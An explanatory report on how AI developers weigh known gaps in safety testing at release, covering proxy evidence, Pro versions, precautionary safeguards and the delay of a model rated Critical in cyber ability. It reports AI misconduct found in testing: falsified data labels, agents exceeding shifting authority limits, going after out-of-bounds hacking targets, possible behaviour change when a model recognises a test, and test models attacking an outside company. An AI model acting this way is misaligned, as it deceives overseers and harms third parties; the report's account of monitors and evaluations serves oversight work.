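# How AI developers weigh known gaps in safety testing when they release a model

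## What an acknowledged gap is and how a release decision is made

Developers of advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour before release. They usually publish the results in a safety document called a system card or model card, which also mentions what the tests did not settle. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. By then, its staff had noticed agents, meaning copies of a model that work through long tasks with software tools, contacting other agents that served the same user in Codex, the company's coding product. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains several measurements of unintended contact between agents, but OpenAI wrote that "none of the measurements below capture" the contact seen in Codex and that work on the tests would continue.

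A safety evaluation tests what dangerous things a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Coverage is the share of relevant dangers, model versions and conditions of use that the evaluations address. Nobody can state it as a percentage, since nobody has a complete list of these, but one can still see that a given test extends coverage or that a given omission leaves a hole. An acknowledged gap is a part of that range which the developer knows, and says, its evaluations do not settle. A developer can know of a gap without disclosing it. If OpenAI had kept quiet about the agents in Codex, only its own managers could have weighed that gap. For anyone weighing it, the gap is a known unknown, meaning a relevant fact that the person is aware of not having.

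### Four kinds of gap

Some gaps are areas with no test at all, such as the contact between agents in Codex. Chemical weapons are a less obvious example, where the gap reflects a deliberate choice about where to spend effort. OpenAI rates biological and chemical danger as a single category and uses its biological tests as the indicator for both, because it considers the biological threat potentially more severe. All ten capability tests that the Astra card lists for the category concern biology.

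Other gaps arise when a test is run on a different version of the model or in a different setting. Apollo Research, a safety lab that looks for deception in AI models, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff to see how Astra would behave. It considers the results more useful for judging risk inside the company than outside it, because internal and external use differ.

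A test can also be too easy or too imprecise to rule out a danger, meaning to show with enough confidence that a model is below a dangerous level. On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 90% once OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI suspects that this test is saturated, meaning that models now score so close to the top that it no longer separates them. Another test, which asks models to predict how mutations change the function of a human protein, is imprecise because its warning line is uncertain. Astra scored 0.40, below the line of 0.60. OpenAI set that line after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, but it concedes that setting the line is difficult, and a line of 0.35 would have put Astra above it.

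Results that look sound may also fail to carry over to real use. One cause is weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to draw an ability out of the model. Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic warned about single-question tests in November 2026, because a model may refuse at first and give way after several follow-up questions. Another is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, which may change how it behaves. Apollo found Astra falsifying data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra voiced awareness of a test in 50.6% of samples. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence in either direction.

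Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is, which is why OpenAI treats its capability scores as a lower bound. Evaluation awareness can make a model look better or worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute saw Astra go after out-of-bounds targets in 60 of 499 simulated hacking exercises, but could not tell how much of this was because the model had recognised the simulation.

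None of this includes gaps that nobody has thought of, which cannot appear in a system card. A developer can only argue in general terms that its list of dangers is long enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such an argument under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient", one of eight claims about misalignment (a model pursuing ends its developer did not intend). OpenAI's first safety framework, of December 2023, set up a process for "unknown risk identification", according to AGORA's archive entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Developers can also discover and acknowledge a gap they had not imagined. Presumably nobody at OpenAI had planned to measure contact between one user's agents until staff saw it happen.

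### From threat list to published report

A safety framework is a developer's written policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The two best known are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI's is in its second version, dated April 2025. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it "remains the foundation" of the company's approach, alongside a newer document about legal duties. Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 in July 2026.

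The process starts from a list of threats. OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, where a model speeds up AI research, including work on itself. OpenAI adds a danger to the list if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy once it happens. Severe means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because a danger must be measurable, one that OpenAI does not yet know how to test gets no threshold, however bad it might be. Nuclear and radiological weapons are among several such dangers on a separate research list, partly because OpenAI believes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

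The four thresholds in Anthropic's table cover helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, replacing scarce experts in making novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. None covers cyberattacks, so a missing cyber test would be a gap under OpenAI's framework but not under Anthropic's, although the danger to the public would be the same.

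OpenAI then runs a set of automated tests on every model the framework covers. Each test has an indicative threshold, which is a score set in advance. Reaching it suggests that the model may have become dangerous. OpenAI runs the tests with the strongest settings, its best supporting software, and a version of the model that rarely refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Slower methods, such as attacks on the model by human experts or laboratory studies, are then used to check the automated results.

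The company compares these results with its capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, defined in a safety framework, that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two in each category, High and Critical. In biology, High means giving a novice meaningful help towards a known threat, and Critical includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Test scores don't directly measure either, so somebody has to judge whether a model has reached them. Astra exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of four biological tests for High and on none of four for Critical, and OpenAI treated it as High. When a model exceeds no indicative threshold on the automated tests, the reviewers may conclude that it is below High and recommend nothing further. A test that nobody ran can't produce a score that challenges this conclusion. Under the framework, reviewers are supposed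 to weigh all the available evidence, and a missing test can count as part of it, but only if someone raises it.

Anthropic's policy asks for "a strong argument" that risk is low rather than fixed scores, on the ground that nobody can yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide the matter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic at first committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's stated reason was that if one careful company paused, careless ones could set the pace of development.

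If a model exceeds a threshold, OpenAI's staff write a Safeguards Report on how severe harm could come about, how well each protection works and how much risk remains, along with "any notable limitations with the information provided". Acknowledged gaps in the testing of safeguards formally enter OpenAI's decision through these stated limitations. Models with High capability must have sufficient safeguards before release, and those with Critical capability must also have them during development. At the Critical level, the April 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Astra, which reached Critical in cybersecurity, is the company's first model at that level.

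The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions, but it cannot block a decision. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may reject the group's advice or decide without it. The same leadership appoints the group's members and its chair. The board of directors may reverse a decision.

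At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the risk assessment, and colleagues check it for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors, but the procedure gives neither a veto over ordinary decisions. Both bodies must explicitly approve a decision when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the model's marginal risk being low, meaning that it adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

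In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the policy has "no pre-deployment gate mechanism" and that Anthropic can always find its own argument strong enough. This seems half right. The current version does require the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve relevant deployment decisions. But no test result stops a release by itself, and the people who approve releases work for the company that wants to release the model. OpenAI's numerical thresholds look firmer, but its process also ends with the chief executive accepting whatever risk remains.

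Governments have no vote in either procedure, but they can influence a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) states that the company began that release with a small group of trusted partners at the request of the US government.

Publication is the last step. For major releases, OpenAI commits to disclosing the scope of its testing, the results for each tracked category and its reasons for deploying, with redactions where it considers them necessary. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model and a risk report on its models as a whole every three to six months. These documents may change after launch. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of limitations, adding that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

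### Adding up tested and untested risk

The total risk of a release is the risk in the areas the developer tested plus the risk in the areas it did not. A clean test result lowers the estimated risk in the tested areas, but it gives no information about the untested areas unless something links the two.

Take an example in which every number is invented. A developer worries about two dangerous abilities, A and B, and has a test only for A. It thinks the model has A with a probability of 50%, and that a model with A would lead to a severe incident 4% of the time, so the risk from A is 2%. It puts the probability of B at 25%, again with a 4% chance of an incident, which makes 1%. The total is 3%. (Adding the two slightly overstates the total, because both incidents could happen, but at these sizes the error is negligible.)

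Suppose the test detects A in three out of four models that have it and never raises a false alarm. Of 40 models like this one, 20 have A, and the test misses 5 of them. The 20 models without A also test clean, so 5 of the 25 models with clean results, or 20%, have A. After a clean result, the risk from A is therefore 20% of 4%, or 0.8%.

| Situation | Risk from A (tested) | Risk from B (untested) | Total |
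|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 2.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Clean result, A and B unrelated | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Clean result from a weak test, A and B unrelated | 1.6% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| Clean result, A and B linked | 0.8% | 0.64% | 1.44% |

If the two abilities are unrelated, B accounts for a third of the risk before the test and more than half afterwards. Even a perfect test for A could not bring the total below 1%. The weak test in the table detects A in only one in three of the models that have it, so 40% of the models that pass still have A.

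The last row assumes that A and B tend to occur together, with B present in 40% of models that have A and 10% of models that don't. The overall probability of B is still 25%, but a clean result for A now lowers it to 16%. This reduction depends on the 40% and 10% figures, which a developer could estimate from earlier models that it tested for both abilities. Without such a record, both the link between A and B and the reduction are guesses.

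An area without a test and an untested version both add to the column for B. A test that is too easy, or whose result does not carry over, affects the column for A instead, and the developer may not know whether its test is strong or weak. Dangers that nobody has thought of also add to the column for B, but nobody could justify a figure for them.

### Four views on a known gap

On one view, a developer may release an untested version on evidence from a similar one, because the two are close enough for the result to apply to both. Another approach is to treat a danger that the tests cannot rule out as if it were present and apply the matching safeguards, as OpenAI did when it tightened controls on Astra after judging that the model might reach the Critical level. Some developers would accept the gap if a written case covering all the evidence, such as one of Anthropic's risk reports, shows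 that the overall risk is low enough. The most restrictive view is that the release should wait until someone has run the missing tests. This requires developers who are "willing (or required) to hold it back", a condition that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, names in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for cases when something looks wrong.

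## Releasing an untested version on evidence from a similar one

Two versions of the same model usually have much in common, so developers often test one and release the other based on the results. Those results are proxy evidence, meaning results from a similar model, version or task that developers use in place of a test nobody ran.

The best defence of the practice is that testing every version takes time and adds little. A release now covers a family of models, each at several levels of reasoning effort and in several products, so no developer could test every combination. The tests are also slow. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, spent a week testing two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). In one OpenAI test, GPT-6 Astra took 41 hours under expert supervision to develop an exploit for the official release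 of a web browser. If two versions share the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), testing the second will mostly confirm the results from the first. The same staff could instead work on a danger that has no test, which would probably reduce uncertainty more.

Direct tests are also hard to distinguish from proxies. The two versions SecureBio tested differed slightly from the one OpenAI released, and SecureBio planned to rerun its tests on the released version. Much of the evidence available at any release comes from testing something slightly different from the product, and people disagree about how much difference is acceptable.

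### OpenAI's Pro versions

OpenAI sells its strongest models in a standard version and a more expensive "Pro" version, which uses more computation for each answer. It describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model with a setting for "parallel test time compute", in which the model makes several attempts at a problem at the same time.

When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it published no separate system card. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that such documents are called system cards because safety depends on more than the model. Brundage did not insist on a full round of tests, but wrote that if OpenAI had skipped them because the results would be similar and it had other launches to prepare, it should just say so.

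Two months later, in the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI called the base version's results "strong proxies" for those of the Pro version and said it had therefore not rerun its safety evaluations on Pro. It did test Pro on biology, explaining that extra computation can raise scores and that the base version was already near the High threshold.

OpenAI then released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 without publishing separate safety results for either. In the introduction to the GPT-5.5 system card, in April 2026, OpenAI said that it normally counts results for the base version as results for Pro, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, described this as the usual practice, but found the tests of the base version "pretty thin" and doubted that they would detect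 a new dangerous ability. If he is right, the same doubt applies to Pro, because OpenAI normally relies on those tests for Pro too.

The GPT-6 family also has a Pro version, GPT-6 Astra Pro, which is available to customers on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI gives no separate results for it in the system card's section on dangerous capabilities. This hardly matters in cybersecurity, because Astra is already at Critical, the highest level. The experts who tested it also used the "Ultra" effort setting with up to 64 subagents (helpers that take on parts of the main agent's task), which may well use more computation than a Pro answer. The omission matters more in biology and AI self-improvement, where Astra is still below the next threshold and more computation could bring it closer.

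### What extra attempts add

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p in one attempt. If it makes k independent attempts, they all fail with probability (1−p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1−(1−p)^k. If a selector always picks a correct answer when there is one, the whole system succeeds at that same rate. With p = 0.2 and k = 8, the system succeeds about 83% of the time, compared with 20% for a single attempt, with no change to the model's weights.

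Whether this makes the base version a bad proxy depends on how far its score is from the threshold. The table assumes eight attempts and a threshold of 50%.

| Success in one attempt | Success in eight attempts | Does the base version give the right verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | Yes, both are below |
| 8% | 49% | Yes, but barely |
| 20% | 83% | No, only the eight-attempt system is above |
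| 60% | 99.9% | Yes, both are above |

The base version's score is a misleading proxy for the Pro version's when it falls between roughly 8.3% and 50%. Outside that range, testing the Pro version would not change the decision. This explains the exception for GPT-5, whose base version scored close to the threshold.

Real systems gain less from repeated attempts than the formula suggests, because tasks differ in difficulty. A model that always solves two tasks in ten and never solves the other eight scores 20% whether it gets one attempt or eight. OpenAI's figures for SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, show this effect. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four, whereas the formula, applied to the average, would have predicted 96% within four.

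The selector is the other weak point, because a Pro version has to choose its answer without knowing which is correct, whereas on SRE-Bench a grader finds the best attempt. If it chose correctly only 70% of the time when a correct answer was available, the 83% above would fall to 58%. Extra attempts should help more in cybersecurity than in biology, because correct answers should be easier to identify. A model can run an exploit to see whether it works, but it can't check a laboratory procedure without a laboratory.

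OpenAI did not run GPT-5.5 Pro on its hacking challenges, because the base version had already saturated them. That is reasonable for those challenges, where the score already counted success within 12 attempts, but a saturated test can't show how much more Pro might be able to do. A separate test provided better evidence. OpenAI gave the base version large amounts of computation and automatic checkers that verified its progress in stages, and the model still produced no working exploit of critical severity against well-defended software in standard configurations. This setup is closer to the formula's perfect selector than an ordinary Pro answer is, so the result is good evidence about Pro too.

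In biology, OpenAI did test GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gains were modest. Pro scored 39.26% on general biochemistry, compared with 32.32% for the base version. It scored 16.5% on designing DNA sequences that bind to certain proteins, compared with 13.82% for the base version and far below the warning threshold of 80%. Making two independent attempts with the base version and always choosing the better one would have given about 26%. Pro scored zero on picking out proteins that bind to a target, and the base version scored 0.4%.

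On the multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, the base version of GPT-5.5 fell short of the expert baseline of 80%, while Pro scored 81.67%. That is 49 correct answers out of 60, one more than the baseline requires. The result didn't affect the biology rating, because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as High. If the rating had depended on this test alone, the base version's score would have led to the wrong rating for Pro, though Pro's one-question margin over the baseline could easily be chance.

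### The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro

In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (SOTA means "state of the art"), published in March 2026, Parv Mahajan and a co-author criticised OpenAI for releasing GPT-5.4 Pro with a system card that covered only the base version, GPT-5.4 Thinking. They came across the issue while preparing a study of another model, when they accidentally spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the standard version. On questions about scientific figures, GPT-5.2 Pro did about as well without tools as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did with them. They looked for official safety results to compare and found none. Their median guess was that GPT-5.2 Pro had been the best model available for biology with possible weapons uses for at least two months.

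For GPT-5.4 Pro they collected the capability scores that the developers had published.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.4% | 94.3% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 42.7% | 44.4% | 40.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 58.7% | 51.4% | 53.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 83.3% | 77.1% | 68.8% |
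| BrowseComp (finding facts online) | 89.3% | 85.9% | 84.0% |

GPT-5.4 Pro led on four of the five, and the critics expected it to lead also on tests of virology and other dangerous knowledge. They were willing to bet that OpenAI had not tested it internally as thoroughly as the base version. They also thought it highly unlikely that the model posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters for dangerous content protect its hosted models anyway. They objected to the precedent and to leaving outside researchers with a false picture of what the best systems can do.

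The table is weaker evidence than it seems because it compares GPT-5.4 Pro with its rivals, not with GPT-5.4 Thinking, the base version OpenAI tested. How well Thinking's results stand in for Pro's depends on the difference between the two. If that difference was small, OpenAI's tests of Thinking covered most of what Pro could do.

A commenter replied that Pro is probably the base model making several attempts, with a selector choosing among them. On this view, OpenAI's safety checks should already establish that the base model is safe to release even if a malicious user builds such software around it. Users can get fairly close to Pro by asking the base model the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer, so withholding Pro would deny an attacker little. This makes the reply strong, but it depends on OpenAI having tested the base model with that kind of software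 or left enough margin for it.

The critics then added a correction at the top of their article, accepting that Pro was probably not a separate model and that the practice went back at least to o3-pro. They wrote that they should have looked harder for earlier discussions. Mahajan and the co-author kept their recommendations because people use the whole system, and because OpenAI charges much more for Pro and lists it as a separate model. They also pointed to the biology exception for GPT-5. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-5.4 Pro should have had the same treatment, or whether OpenAI had tested it without publishing the results.

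The commenter seems to be right on the technical question, at least for models far from a threshold. Brundage's point about disclosure still stands, since OpenAI could have said in a few sentences of the system card which tests it had skipped and why. The critics proposed that a team of one to three people at an existing organisation run a standard set of tests whenever a major model comes out without a substantive system card. The main obstacle is cost, since $6,000 for a single benchmark is a lot for such a team, though very little for OpenAI.

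### Smaller models and new products

Developers also use a stronger model's test results as evidence about a weaker one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rules out Critical cyber ability for the largest model, Sol, and applies that result to the smaller Terra and Luna, which did worse on tests such as OpenAI's internal hacking challenges. This inference is safer than one from a base version to Pro, because the untested model should be further below the threshold than the tested one.

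The same reasoning does not work for behaviour, because a smaller model may be less able to cause harm but also worse at following rules. When OpenAI tested whether the models could avoid overwriting a user's data, Sol scored 0.83, Terra 0.81 and Luna 0.73. On difficult requests for gory content, Sol gave an acceptable response 71% of the time and Luna 59%. Yet OpenAI used only Sol when it replayed past ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often the new models would produce forbidden content, so the forecast could be too favourable for Luna.

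With GPT-6, OpenAI applied the same argument across model generations. It did not separately test GPT-6 Luna for Critical biological ability because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests for High ability. This assumes that a model that does worse on the High tests will also do worse on the Critical ones, which is only roughly true. GPT-6 Sol scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on two High tests, virology and troubleshooting laboratory procedures, but slightly above it on two of the four Critical tests.

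The conclusion about Luna is probably still right, because the gaps between the scores and the thresholds are large compared with the differences between models. GPT-5.6 Sol came closest to a Critical threshold on a test of predicting which altered viral shells would package properly, where it scored 0.529 against a threshold of 0.600. GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol all scored between 0.528 and 0.534 on that test. Luna would have to score well above these larger models to reach the threshold.

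A tested model may behave differently when it is built into a new product. In late September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, agents that run continuously on Astra and handle tasks across a user's email, messages and other tools. OpenAI relied on Astra's test results for biological and cyber abilities, but reran many of its behavioural tests because an agent that works unprompted for long periods might act differently from one that answers a single request. It gave Astra simulated time budgets of up to a year, and most results barely changed.

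One new test did show a difference. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks in which the limits of their authority changed without an explicit announcement. They moderately overstepped those limits, for example by carrying information from one task into another, in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. OpenAI saw no severe breaches and noted that the same thing can happen in ordinary coding sessions with several instructions in a row. Still, Astra's results were a reasonable proxy for what the model can do but a poor one for how it behaves over time, because single-task tests could not have revealed that the problem grows with the number of tasks.

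### When no direct test exists

A Pro version can be tested if anyone doubts the proxy, but OpenAI had no definitive test for the long-range autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. Long-range autonomy is the ability to pursue a goal over a long period without human direction. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity, but used proxies to judge its autonomy and concluded that the model was not autonomous enough to require additional safeguards against misalignment.

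The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI's framework required those safeguards for any model with that cyber rating. It said that releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without them broke California's SB 53, which holds developers to their published frameworks. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards for models that combine High cyber ability with long-range autonomy. It said it was confident it had complied with the law.

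Even on OpenAI's reading, the exemption depended on the model lacking an ability that OpenAI could not measure directly. In biology, it could measure the difference between GPT-5.5 Pro and the base version. It had no such comparison for long-range autonomy, so it could not say how often its proxies were wrong or how much margin to leave. Anthropic's survey of its own staff about Claude Opus 4.6 has the same weakness. A developer in this position can collect more proxies, but if they all measure performance on short tasks, their agreement is weak evidence about what a model would do over weeks.

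## Treating a danger that cannot be ruled out as if it were present

When proxies don't settle whether a danger is real, a developer can assume it is and apply the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI did this in February 2026 for the hacking abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, the same model whose autonomy it had judged using proxies. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level in cybersecurity but could not rule this out, so it activated the High safeguards.

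This reverses the usual burden of proof, because staff must show that a model isn't dangerous before they leave safeguards off. Anthropic's written policy in 2025 required the company to apply a higher standard of protection to models that had reached a capability threshold, and also to models that it had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below one.

OpenAI's commitment is weaker than Anthropic's, which obliged the company to act when tests were inconclusive. Under its framework, OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even without a formal finding. But its reviewers may also clear a model that stays below the warning scores on the automated tests. OpenAI therefore decides case by case and describes the decision as precautionary.

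### When a safeguard is worth its cost

The case for the rule is a comparison of costs. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, and L the loss to expect if it is real and the developer adds no safeguard. Let r be the share of that loss that the safeguard would prevent, and C the cost of the safeguard, including the trouble it causes legitimate users. The developer should add the safeguard if

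p × r × L > C.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, releasing it unprotected would cause an expected loss of $2 billion, and a $40 million safeguard would halve that loss. The expected saving is 10% × 50% × $2 billion, or $100 million, so the safeguard is worth adding even though the model probably lacks the ability. If a developer added the safeguard to ten such models, on average nine would not need it, but the expected saving of $1 billion would still exceed the total cost of $400 million.

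| Case | Expected saving | Cost | Add the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $100 million | $40 million | Yes |
| Better tests lower p to 3% | $30 million | $40 million | No |
| The safeguard prevents only 10% of the loss | $20 million | $40 million | No |
| The safeguard blocks so much useful work that it costs $150 million | $100 million | $150 million | No |

The break-even probability is C ÷ (r × L), which is 4% in the example. The danger is "ruled out" when p falls below 4%, because the safeguard is then no longer worth its cost. If a test never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers p from 10% to below 4% only when the test detects the ability in more than 62.5% of the models that have it. A clean result from a test that detects the ability less often would not justify leaving the safeguard off.

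Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic put numbers on these quantities when announcing the decisions described below, and p and L are very hard to estimate. The developer and its customers bear C, while most of L would fall on the public, so a company that counted only its own losses would add safeguards too late.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier of protection it had not used before. The tier was for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had found the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, far enough below that threshold, but could not conclude the same about Opus 4. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that Opus 4 did clearly better on some weapons-related proxy tasks,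 and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. It added that a model's status takes longer to determine the closer the model is to a threshold.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate models that read Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights against theft. Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some legitimate questions, offered exemptions to vetted organisations, and reserved the right to remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It judged that Claude Sonnet 4 did not come close to the threshold, so the rule did not require the same protections for that model.

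In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks with a browser and other tools, and treated it as having High capability in biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* reported no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged this uncertainty in a public post quoted by Fortune (2025), but argued that releasing the model without safeguards against that risk would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended OpenAI's decision as an example to other developers.

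A review on the blog AI Lab Watch, *ChatGPT Agent*, found that the new model performed much like earlier ones such as o3, which OpenAI had released three months before without High safeguards. If so, there was about as much reason for caution in April as in July. OpenAI may have treated the models differently because the safeguards were ready by July. That would be a defensible reason, but it would mean that a developer's judgment that it "cannot rule out" a danger depends partly on what it is prepared to do about that danger.

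### The delay of Astra

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on July 21. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI's production safeguards were off as part of the test procedure. Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* reported that OpenAI learned of the attack only a week after it happened. Astra, which was still in development, was not involved.

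OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on its latest models intended for release. It used this time to harden its training systems after the attack, so the "cannot rule out" rule explains at most part of the pause.

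On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model's cyber capability as Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

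OpenAI's framework calls for a halt in development at this level. The company instead announced stricter controls for Astra, including isolated test environments, encrypted weights and restricted network access, and paused only the activities that did not yet meet them. It also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

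Whether this counts as the promised halt depends on how one reads the framework. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards, and the company specified several on the day it announced the problem. Fortune (2026) described the framework as a commitment to pause development at this threshold, and reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company therefore had to write a Critical standard when the model already existed.

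*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gave more detail that day. The two-week pause was over, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller training runs and tests continued. Some work on Astra already met the new requirements and continued. A significant number of other Astra workloads stayed paused, and OpenAI planned to resume safety and alignment research first.

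The post also described the monitoring system, in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the work it monitors, one of the few published figures for any part of C.

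OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model on September 3, 27 days after saying it could not rule out the danger.

### The tests behind the Critical finding

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected the score was inflated because some of the flaws might have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one from 2024 and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used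 two previously unknown flaws during the test.

ExploitGym is harder because it gives no credit for partial progress. A model has to turn a known flaw into an attack that runs its own code on the target, and Astra did this in 42.4% of cases, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. In the system card, OpenAI also compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests that use private programs or require the model to look for new flaws. Irregular, an outside security lab, ran two of these tests.

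| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench: analysing programs without source code, within four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench: breaking software like that used to contain models | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular): attacking real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular): long attacks with many steps, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

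None of these scores directly shows that a model is Critical. The closest evidence came from two trials in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but were not allowed to give it ideas. In one trial, Astra produced a working attack on a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release. In the other trial, it took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

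This is strong evidence that Astra can do such things. But the definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes success against one browser and one operating system. Irregular found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. A strict reader of the definition could have argued on September 1 that the question was still open, but under the "cannot rule out" rule, the safeguards would have stayed in place either way.

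### Safeguards and staged access

OpenAI planned for the possibility that a malicious user would attack hardened systems with Astra's help, and that Astra itself would take unauthorised action. To guard against malicious users, it trained the model to refuse more requests and kept the classifiers that screen conversations. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI's attack software had written the prompts to defeat earlier models. OpenAI gives accounts that look risky a version with stricter limits.

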